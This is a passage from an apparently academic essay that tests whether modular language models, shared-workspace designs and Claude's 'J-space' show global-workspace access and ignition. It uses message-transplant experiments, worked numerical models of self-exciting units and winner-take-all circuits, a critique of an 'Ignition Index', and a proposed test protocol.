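| Combined answers, three messages transplanted | 2,001 | 2,001 |
| Both query tests succeed | 2,013 of 2,015 | 1,890 of 1,914 |

Without competition, the models were just as accurate, depended on the broadcast just as much and still combined its content with their own memories. The only clear difference was that a single transplanted message had less effect, and replacing the source's messages from the first three rounds removed that difference. Learned weights therefore concentrate the content in one message, but the receiver can also use content spread across several weaker messages.

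Equal weights do so little harm here because they weaken the source's signal in every case, so a receiver can learn to respond more strongly to it. Suppose the source writes 10 in one position of its message and the other modules write 0 there. With a learned weight of 0.97, the broadcast contains 9.7 in that position. With a fixed weight of 0.2 it contains 2, which is about five times weaker.

The competition in AFGW is also fairly predictable. In four models trained on fewer examples, the source's average weight in the third round was between 0.956 and 0.995, and the source had the largest weight in every case examined. Across two unrelated inputs with the same type of question, only about 2 to 4 per cent of the weight moved between candidates. The type of question nearly determines the winner. Removing the competition therefore loses little information, because the receiver can already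 determine from the question which module has the missing fact.

The weights still matter in a network that has learned to rely on them. In the same four models, the researchers set the source's weight to zero in the third round and gave its share to the null option. Correct answers fell from 333–364 out of 512 to 198–236. A transplanted message had at most 3 per cent of its full effect at a weight of 0.01, and 46 to 60 per cent at a weight of 0.3. A gate can therefore block a message or let it through, but a network trained without a gate can learn to use messages equally well.

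Together with the story models, this result shows that selection and use can occur separately. The story models had a competition but did not use the broadcast, while the models with fixed weights used it without a competition. The presence or absence of a gate in a network is therefore not evidence of whether the modules use what is broadcast. Similarly, top-k selection can ensure that only a few modules write, but whether the others use the result depends on what they have learned.

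The experiment doesn't show that competition is useless in general. AFGW has only four modules, and the two without records contribute no words from the input, so an equal mixture contains few competing contents. With thousands of candidates, an equal mixture would give each a tiny share, and the important one could have little effect. In the Associative Transformer, where thousands of tokens compete for the slots, accuracy fell when dense attention replaced top-k selection.

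AFGW never uses top-k selection. In the trained models, keeping only the highest-scoring message would probably change little, since the source already has nearly all the weight. Training with a hard cutoff from the start could give different results, because modules whose messages weren't selected would get no gradient through those messages.

### Slots, direct messages and a second route

He and Wu also trained two models in which four slots replaced the single broadcast, in the style of Goyal and colleagues' shared workspace. Transplanting one message raised the number of combined answers from 22 to 235 out of 512 in one model and from 24 to 213 in the other. Transplanting three messages raised the numbers to 432 and 416, about as often as these models got such questions right without intervention. The content was apparently spread over several rounds of writing. Both query tests then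 succeeded for at least 98 per cent of the changed outputs.

Evidence for shared workspaces had come mostly from accuracy, and this result fills a gap by showing that modules can learn to combine what they read from slots with information they already hold. He and Wu don't specify whether their modules wrote to the slots by soft or top-k competition, so the result doesn't show which of the two promotes use of the broadcast.

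Two models with no shared workspace also passed the test. Each receiver in these models attended directly to the other modules' messages, and transplanting one message produced the combined answer in 410 of 512 cases in one model and 399 in the other. The test therefore detects whether a receiver uses a message, regardless of the channel that delivered it. Showing that a network that passes also has a broadcast requires separate evidence, such as the three-receiver experiment.

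Another variant shows how ablation can miss a channel that is in use. The researchers added a second connection between the two reading modules and switched the workspace off in half of the training examples, so that the models learned to use either route. The two models then lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was zeroed, which makes it look almost unnecessary. But a transplanted message still changed 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. This matters for ordinary transformers because information can usually take more than one path through the residual stream.

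### From a small model to large ones

The tests are exact because AFGW's size and design let the researchers know every route a message can take. But that size and design also limit what AFGW can show. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that very simple models can reveal whether a theory is coherent and what it predicts. But a handful of neurons can often implement the mechanism that a theory identifies with consciousness, and there is no independent way to check whether such a network is conscious. AFGW therefore provides evidence only about access. It also can't show that larger models develop similar receivers when nobody has divided them into separate memories.

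He and Wu also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer with about 200 times as many parameters. The model first named the owner of an object, then saw a table of locker codes and had to give that person's code. Replacing the internal representation of the name with one from another input raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. This time the tests of the lookup targeted the model's attention to the table, and both succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed. He and Wu knew where to intervene because they had designed the task so that a single name carried the information. Researchers looking for a workspace in a large model would first have to find both the message and the parts that read it.

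Accuracy can be a misleading measure of whether a model uses a message's content. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, studied pairs of language-model agents that exchange internal vectors instead of text. On competition mathematics, a message from the other agent raised the accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters by 15.00 percentage points. A message written for a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the message matching the problem.

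On school mathematics, the messages affected the same model's answers even though its overall accuracy fell by only 1.00 point. A message for the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of those points. The mathematics tests used only 60 and 100 problems for this model, so the exact figures are uncertain. The comparison also doesn't show whether the receiving agent combined the content with its own reasoning or merely passed it on.

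He and Wu name the J-space, the widely read part of Claude's residual stream, as the natural next target for their tests. Existing experiments already suggest some use of this kind. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space, the model often answered with China's capital, which it had to retrieve from its own knowledge. Dehaene and Naccache point to another experiment, in which the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. The model used the new content when it answered questions, naming French as the passage's language and giving "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but not when it continued the passage, which it still wrote in Spanish.

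## Whether hard selection amounts to ignition

In the neuronal version of global workspace theory, a content enters the workspace through ignition, and some engineers now use that word for sparse selection. *Resonant Sparse Geometry Networks* (2026), for example, describes a network whose nodes and input tokens are points in a curved space. Each token switches on the nodes near it, a step that the paper calls ignition and compares with ignition in the brain. A node's starting activation is

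e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the node's distance from the nearest token and σ sets how far a token's influence reaches. A node at a distance of σ gets an activation of 0.61, one at 2σ gets 0.14 and one at 3σ gets 0.01.

The activation declines smoothly, with no threshold, and no node has yet affected any other. This resembles the first response of the brain's sensory areas, which comes before ignition in global workspace theory. Top-k selection is a better candidate for ignition, because each competitor is either selected or not.

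### The five marks in each design

The table applies the five marks of ignition to the main designs. AFGW is He and Wu's small language model, and the J-space is the widely read part of Claude's residual stream.

| Design | Threshold on strength | All-or-none outcome | Self-amplification and persistence | Spread to distant processors | Exclusion of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k expert routing | No | Yes, for experts | No | No | Yes, among experts |
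| Top-k sparse attention | No | Yes, for each query | No | No | Yes, for each query |
| Mixture-of-depths | No | Yes, for each block | No | Only to other winners | Yes, for each block |
| Recurrent independent mechanisms | No | Yes, for updates | Persistence only | No | Yes, for one step |
| Shared workspace, top-k writing | No | Partly | Persistence, possibly amplification | Yes | Yes, for one stage |
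| Shared workspace, soft writing | No | No | Persistence, possibly amplification | Yes | No |
| Slot Attention | No | No | Sometimes, over its rounds | No | Partly |
| Perceiver | No | No | Persistence between time steps | Partly | No |
| AFGW | No | No | Possible over four rounds | Yes | No |
| J-space | Not tested | Yes, between two rivals | Across layers only | Yes, to many later components | Partly |

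Several of these answers are open to dispute. The top-k designs have no threshold on strength because their cutoffs are relative. A null option would add such a threshold only if it had a fixed score and could take one of the k places. The null option in recurrent independent mechanisms can't take a place, and the one in AFGW weakens the broadcast gradually instead of blocking it. Mixture-of-depths comes closer to having a threshold when it generates text, because it then evaluates each token separately, but its cutoff still reflects a comparison with other tokens.

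The all-or-none outcome is also less clear than it looks. In expert routing, an expert either runs or doesn't, but the token it processes was in the network all along. In a shared workspace with top-k writing, a module either writes or doesn't, but the slot's input gate can then admit its content at any strength. If the winning module's value is 0.4, an input gate of 0.1 adds 0.04 to the slot and a gate of 0.9 adds 0.34. Dehaene and Naccache would probably accept some such variation, because they allow in their 2026 commentary that the contents of a workspace can vary in intensity, provided that their presence is all-or-nothing. A gate close to zero would be a bigger problem, because a module could then win the competition while hardly any of its content entered the slot.

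Top-k selection most resembles ignition in excluding rivals, but the exclusion is brief. An ignited state can block a later stimulus, whereas each top-k step compares scores afresh, and the previous winner has no advantage unless something in the network has kept its score high.

### A unit that stays on

A single self-exciting unit shows what a bare top-k choice lacks. This is the feedback loop from the account of ignition, with an external input I added:

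x ← s(10(x + I − 0.5))

Without input, the unit's activity rests at 0.007. An input of 0.1 raises it to 0.019 after one step and 0.022 after two, and it stays near 0.02 for as long as the input lasts. An input of 0.3 raises it to 0.13, 0.32, 0.78 and 0.997 over four steps. If the input then stops, the activity settles at 0.993.

The input's duration matters as well as its strength. If the input of 0.3 lasts only two steps, the activity reaches 0.32 and then falls to 0.15, 0.03 and 0.01. A third step of input is enough to keep the unit on. Dehaene and Changeux's simulation had a critical duration of the same kind.

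A constant input has to exceed about 0.18 to drive the unit to high activity. An input of 0.17 leaves the unit at 0.07. With an input of 0.19, activity stays below 0.2 for eleven steps and then climbs to 0.98 by the sixteenth, so a constant input can produce a late and sudden response.

Suppose instead that a network makes a top-1 choice between one candidate, whose score equals the input, and a null option with a fixed score of 0.2. The candidate loses with an input of 0.1 and wins with an input of 0.3, which matches the outcome for the self-exciting unit. But when the input stops, the candidate's score drops to zero and it loses at the next step, however many times it has won, because the rule depends only on the current scores.

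### Whether slots supply the missing memory

The slots of a shared workspace persist from one stage to the next, so they could provide this record. But storing a content differs from amplifying it. If a slot's forget gate is 0.9 and nothing new enters, a content of 0.6 falls to 0.35 after five stages and a content of 0.3 falls to 0.18, so the weaker one is still half as strong as the other. In the self-exciting unit, by contrast, any activity above the threshold grows to the same high level.

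A shared workspace also contains a feedback loop, because the modules read the slots and can write back what they have read. With suitable weights, Goyal and colleagues' equations for the gates can turn this loop into something like ignition. Consider a slot that holds one number, M, after the external input has ended. Let the forget gate be 0.5, let the input gate be s(5 tanh(M)), and let the modules propose 80 per cent of what they read as the new content. The slot then changes according to

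M ← s(5 tanh(M)) × tanh(0.8M) + 0.5M

A starting value of 0.05 shrinks towards zero, while one of 0.2 grows to 0.73 after ten stages and settles at about 1.76. The threshold between these outcomes is close to 0.1. The slot amplifies its content because a fuller slot opens its input gate wider and admits more of what the modules send back.

These weights were chosen to produce the effect, and a trained network may not learn similar ones. Goyal and colleagues measured their networks' task performance, which doesn't show whether a slot amplifies its contents after the input ends. In their transformers, each stage is a layer, so the loop can run at most once per layer. The equations also work the same way with soft writing. Top-k selection can keep rivals out of a slot, but any amplification has to come from the loop.

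### Winner-take-all circuits

A network can also use a loop to make the selection. In a winner-take-all circuit, the candidates suppress each other until only the strongest remains active. Suppose each candidate's activity starts at its score and, in every round, falls by 0.2 times the total activity of the others, with negative results set to zero. The table shows this process for candidates A, B, C and D, with the scores of 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and −0.5 from the earlier top-k example.

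| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After three rounds only A is active, which is the same result as top-1 selection. If the inhibition stops when two units are left, A and B remain, as in top-2 selection. A circuit can therefore make a top-k choice without sorting the scores.

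Unlike a sorting step, the circuit takes longer when the candidates are close. A unit that starts at 2.0 silences one that starts at 1.0 in three rounds, but a unit that starts at 1.1 takes eight. A disturbance during those eight rounds could change the winner. The circuit also keeps its winner active after the scores are removed, because each unit retains whatever activity the others don't suppress.

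Inhibition alone still sets no minimum strength for winning. If all the scores are a hundred times smaller, A wins with an activity of 0.0138. To reproduce all the timing and strength effects of ignition, a circuit also needs self-excitation. Dehaene and Changeux's simulation had both inhibition and self-excitation.

When self-exciting units also inhibit each other, the active unit can keep excluding the other after its own input ends. Suppose there are two such units, A and B, and each unit's activity is multiplied by 0.5 and subtracted from the other's input. If A is already on and its input has ended, an input of 0.3 leaves B's activity at about 0.001, although it would have switched B on if A had been off. B now needs an input of about 0.68 to switch on. A top-1 choice based on the current inputs would have selected B immediately.

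### Does ignition need a loop?

The argument for treating an all-or-none outcome as sufficient is that the processors reading a workspace have the same content to work with, however it got there. Feedback may just be how the brain reaches a clear decision with slow, noisy cells, and a computer that can compare scores exactly wouldn't need it. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) also defines ignition by its effect, as a rapid rise in influence across the whole system that depends on the system's state or the strength of its activity. This definition doesn't require a late response, a particular frequency or a fixed place in the brain.

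Gurnee and colleagues add that a feedforward network can reproduce as many steps of a recurrent network as it has layers. Suppose four successive layers each apply the formula for the self-exciting unit. With an input of 0.3 the last layer outputs 0.997, and with an input of 0.1 it outputs 0.022. Four steps of the loop give the same numbers, yet in this network no layer affects an earlier one. So a sharp decision at one moment doesn't require a loop.

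VanRullen and Kanai (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*, propose a workspace that connects separately trained networks, such as one for vision and one for language. Attention selects a network whose content matches the current task, or one with an exceptionally strong or surprising input. The workspace translates that content into the format of every other network, and each translation feeds back into the shared representation and can change it. VanRullen and Kanai suggest that ignition "might" be this long-lasting reverberation. Selection comes before ignition in their design, so a top-k rule could make the selection, but ignition would still require the reverberation.

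The strongest reason to require a loop is that it explains why the threshold, the all-or-none outcome and the persistence occur together. An engineer can build each separately, with a null option, a top-k cutoff and a memory slot, but then nothing guarantees that content passing the cutoff will last. The feedforward copy also has limited persistence, because it can maintain a state only until the last layer, whereas the loop can maintain one for as long as it runs.

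*From cacophony to hierarchy* explains why some theorists would reject the feedforward copy even for a brief process. They hold that consciousness depends on the physical causes inside a system, and the copy's later parts never act on its earlier ones. If consciousness depends on the computation instead, the copy counts, because it computes the same thing. This disagreement matters for whether a system has experiences. Access depends on what information a system can use, so the computational view is more relevant to it, and on that view the copy's main weakness is how briefly it can hold a content.

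Access may not need ignition at all. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's account with Daniel Dennett's idea of "fame in the brain". For Dennett, a content can be more or less famous, depending on how many processes it can influence, and there is no single workspace with a clear boundary.

Some evidence fits this view. Some visual illusions make one object look smaller than another of the same size, yet people open their fingers equally wide when they reach for either. People also adjust their posture using information from many sources that they can't fully report. Schwitzgebel says a defender of ignition could reply that such cases may be unusual, that unconscious processes may exchange some information directly, and that people may report their experiences incompletely. He regards the issue as unsettled,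 although the all-or-nothing view currently dominates.

The examples show that information can reach some processes and not others. They are weaker evidence that a content can be halfway into the state that lets people report it, and Sergent and colleagues found two distinct states at the threshold of hearing in their vowel experiment. But if Dennett is right, a hard cutoff has no special importance. A soft workspace that gives one message a weight of 0.97 and another 0.01 would make the first more famous, provided the modules use it.

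Expert routing does not count as ignition on any of the three views, because the selection itself doesn't admit, sustain or spread a content. A shared workspace with top-k writing is a much better candidate, because it can produce an all-or-none difference in what other modules receive, although its gates may blur that difference. If ignition requires amplification, whether the workspace qualifies depends on what the loop between modules and slots has learned to do.

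### Ambiguous inputs in Claude

Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated" in Claude. They accept that the J-space has limited capacity, but this doesn't establish that contents enter it abruptly and in competition with each other.

One proposed test for ignition is to show images at increasing contrast to a model that accepts pictures. If ignition occurs, the J-space should switch on at a certain contrast, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At exactly that contrast, responses should fall into two groups across runs. Another proposed test is to ask the model to hold two concepts in mind, because one concept should make it harder for the other to enter the J-space.

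Another of their tests is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts an event that begins a second or two after the signal has ended. Dehaene and Naccache hold that this requires conscious access, whereas learning can occur without it when the signal and the event overlap. Jack Lindsey, one of the J-space researchers at Anthropic, suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last. For example, if "violin" comes first, "river" always comes last, with a varying number of words in between.

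In preliminary results, removing J-space content impaired the model's completions when there was a long gap but not when there was none. This suggests that the J-space helps connect the two words. It doesn't establish that "violin" stayed active throughout the gap, because attention can retrieve it from the position of the first word.

After Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft, the Anthropic team added an experiment with ambiguous inputs. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they describe how they replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of the vectors for two countries, A and B:

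v = (1 − α)v(B) + αv(A)

They put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and increased α from 0 to 1. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. For example, if B alone produces (0, 2), A alone produces (4, 2) and the mixture produces (1, 3), the mixture has moved one of the four units from B to A, so its share is 0.25. Movement at right angles to the line from B to A doesn't count.

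In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α. From about 38 per cent through the network, where the workspace layers begin, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched between them at a particular value of α. This measurement doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the lens can't have created the effect. The researchers then split the activation into its J-space part and the rest. Both parts switched more sharply in later layers, but the J-space part switched somewhat more sharply than the rest and reached its sharpest point earlier.

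Gurnee and colleagues also looked at individual responses at the value of α that was most ambiguous on average for each pair of countries. In the early layers, most shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the network, the J-space shares had separated into one group near 0 and another near 1, while many shares outside the J-space were still in between. By the middle of the workspace layers, the shares outside the J-space had separated too.

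These results are the best evidence so far that something like ignition occurs in a language model. Gurnee and colleagues compare them with earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who found that middle-layer representations stay almost constant as the input changes and then switch at a boundary, as they would in a winner-take-all competition.

But the two groups came from different prompts, whereas in the experiments on people they came from repetitions of the same stimulus. If one sentence switches from B to A at α = 0.45 and another at α = 0.55, they will fall into different groups at α = 0.5 even if each gives the same response every time. Repeating one prompt with small random disturbances to the activations would match the human experiments more closely.

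The experiment also tested which of two contents wins, not whether a single faint content enters the workspace. A top-1 choice between A and B would switch just as abruptly. The better evidence for ignition is that the switch becomes sharper over many layers, mostly between about 21 and 42 per cent of the way through the network. A single top-1 step would create the sharp boundary all at once, whereas the feedforward copy of the self-exciting unit would sharpen it gradually.

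A test with two tasks gave mixed evidence on whether contents exclude each other. The model had to copy a sentence while thinking about two subjects, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. When one subject was in the J-space at a given token, the other was there 46 per cent of the time. The figure was 53 per cent in a control where the two subjects came from separate prompts, so the subjects hardly interfered with each other.

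When the model had to both think about a subject and work out 3² − 2, the overlap was 9 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the control. The arithmetic answer reached the top of the J-space somewhere in the response in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the model had no other subject to think about. A calculation seems to need a token position largely to itself, but the model can alternate between the two tasks across positions. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether this competition resembles the sharp competition in the brain.

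Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes the space as a "working memory" for intermediate results during a single pass through the network. This description fits the evidence without assuming that activity reverberates. Dehaene and Naccache call the near absence of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference from the brain. They add that successive layers might partly substitute for successive moments in the brain, and that a model also forms a loop when it reads the words it has just written.

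### The Ignition Index

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, proposed a way to compare ignition across models. At each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to read a linguistic property from the residual stream, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The next step was to fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of the classifiers across the layers:

accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − m)))

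Here ℓ is the layer, m is the midpoint of the rise, low and high are the accuracies before and after the rise, and the index β is the rise's steepness.

The index averaged 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, which has no attention. When Rahbar shuffled the labels on the training examples, the average fell from 113.1 to 11.8 in the 11 models that completed this check, so the index depends on real linguistic information.

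But it measures how suddenly information becomes readable as depth increases at a fixed input strength, whereas ignition concerns how the response changes as the input gets stronger. Rahbar varied the strength by masking parts of the text and predicted that stronger signals would produce steeper curves, but the results didn't confirm this. We also can't tell from average accuracy whether individual responses fall into two groups, for the same reason that we can't tell from the average response to a faint vowel.

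The steepness values are hard to interpret too. In 23 per cent of cases, the fit reached the maximum allowed value of 300. A curve with steepness β rises from 10 to 90 per cent of its range over 4.39/β units of depth. If the whole network has a depth of 1, a β of 130 gives a rise over 0.034, less than one layer in a 24-layer model. With only one measurement per layer, a curve that steep is almost impossible to distinguish from an even steeper one.

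Huginn, a recurrent model that passes its activity through the same block many times, had an index of 234.8 across repetitions and 111.0 across depth. Rahbar concedes that transitions between the layers of a standard transformer aren't reverberation, and none of the 12 models was a mixture of experts. The index therefore provides no evidence about whether top-k routing produces ignition.

### A protocol for a top-k workspace

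The tests that Dehaene and Naccache propose for Claude would work well on a shared workspace with top-k writing, because its designers know which modules write and which only read. A recurrent version would be best, since it can keep running after the input ends. Researchers should measure the content in a module that lost the competition, because the list of winners is all-or-none by design and would pass some of the tests automatically.

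1. Graded strength: increase the strength of one content from zero, first against a fixed rival and then with no rival.
2. Trials at the threshold: set the strength where the content gets in about half the time, add a little noise and repeat the same input many times.
3. Two rival contents: let one content win, end its input, and then present a second.
4. Removal of the input: after a content has won, replace the input with blanks and continue for many steps.

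The table shows what to expect from a network that makes a new selection at each step, a network whose slots only store what the winners write, and a network that ignites.

| Test | Top-k choice without memory | Top-k choice with passive slots | Ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded strength | The content enters when it overtakes its rival, and at any strength if it has none | The same | A threshold remains when the content has no rival |
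| Trials at the threshold | Two groups as soon as selection takes place | The same | Graded responses at first, then two groups |
| Two rival contents | The second wins immediately | The second enters and may mix with the first | The first keeps the second out for a time, unless the second is much stronger |
| Removal of the input | The content disappears at the next step | The content stays or fades in proportion to what the winner wrote | The content stays at a similar level, however strong the original input was |

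Responses that fall into two groups at the threshold wouldn't be enough on their own to show ignition, since noise can push a candidate above or below a top-k cutoff on different runs. The timing is more informative, because the brain's response in the vowel experiment was graded at first and separated into two states only later.

The graded-strength test is also harder to interpret if the workspace has a null option with a fixed score. Such a network has a threshold even when a content has no rival, but it may not amplify that content. Removing the input would then distinguish it from a network that ignites.

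If a content persists, a further intervention can show why. The researchers could let it become established, end the input, and stop the modules from writing it back to the slot while leaving the slot's memory intact. In the worked example with the slot, the content would then fall from 1.76 to 0.88 and then to 0.44, because the forget gate keeps only half of it each time. A passive slot would hold its content as long as before.
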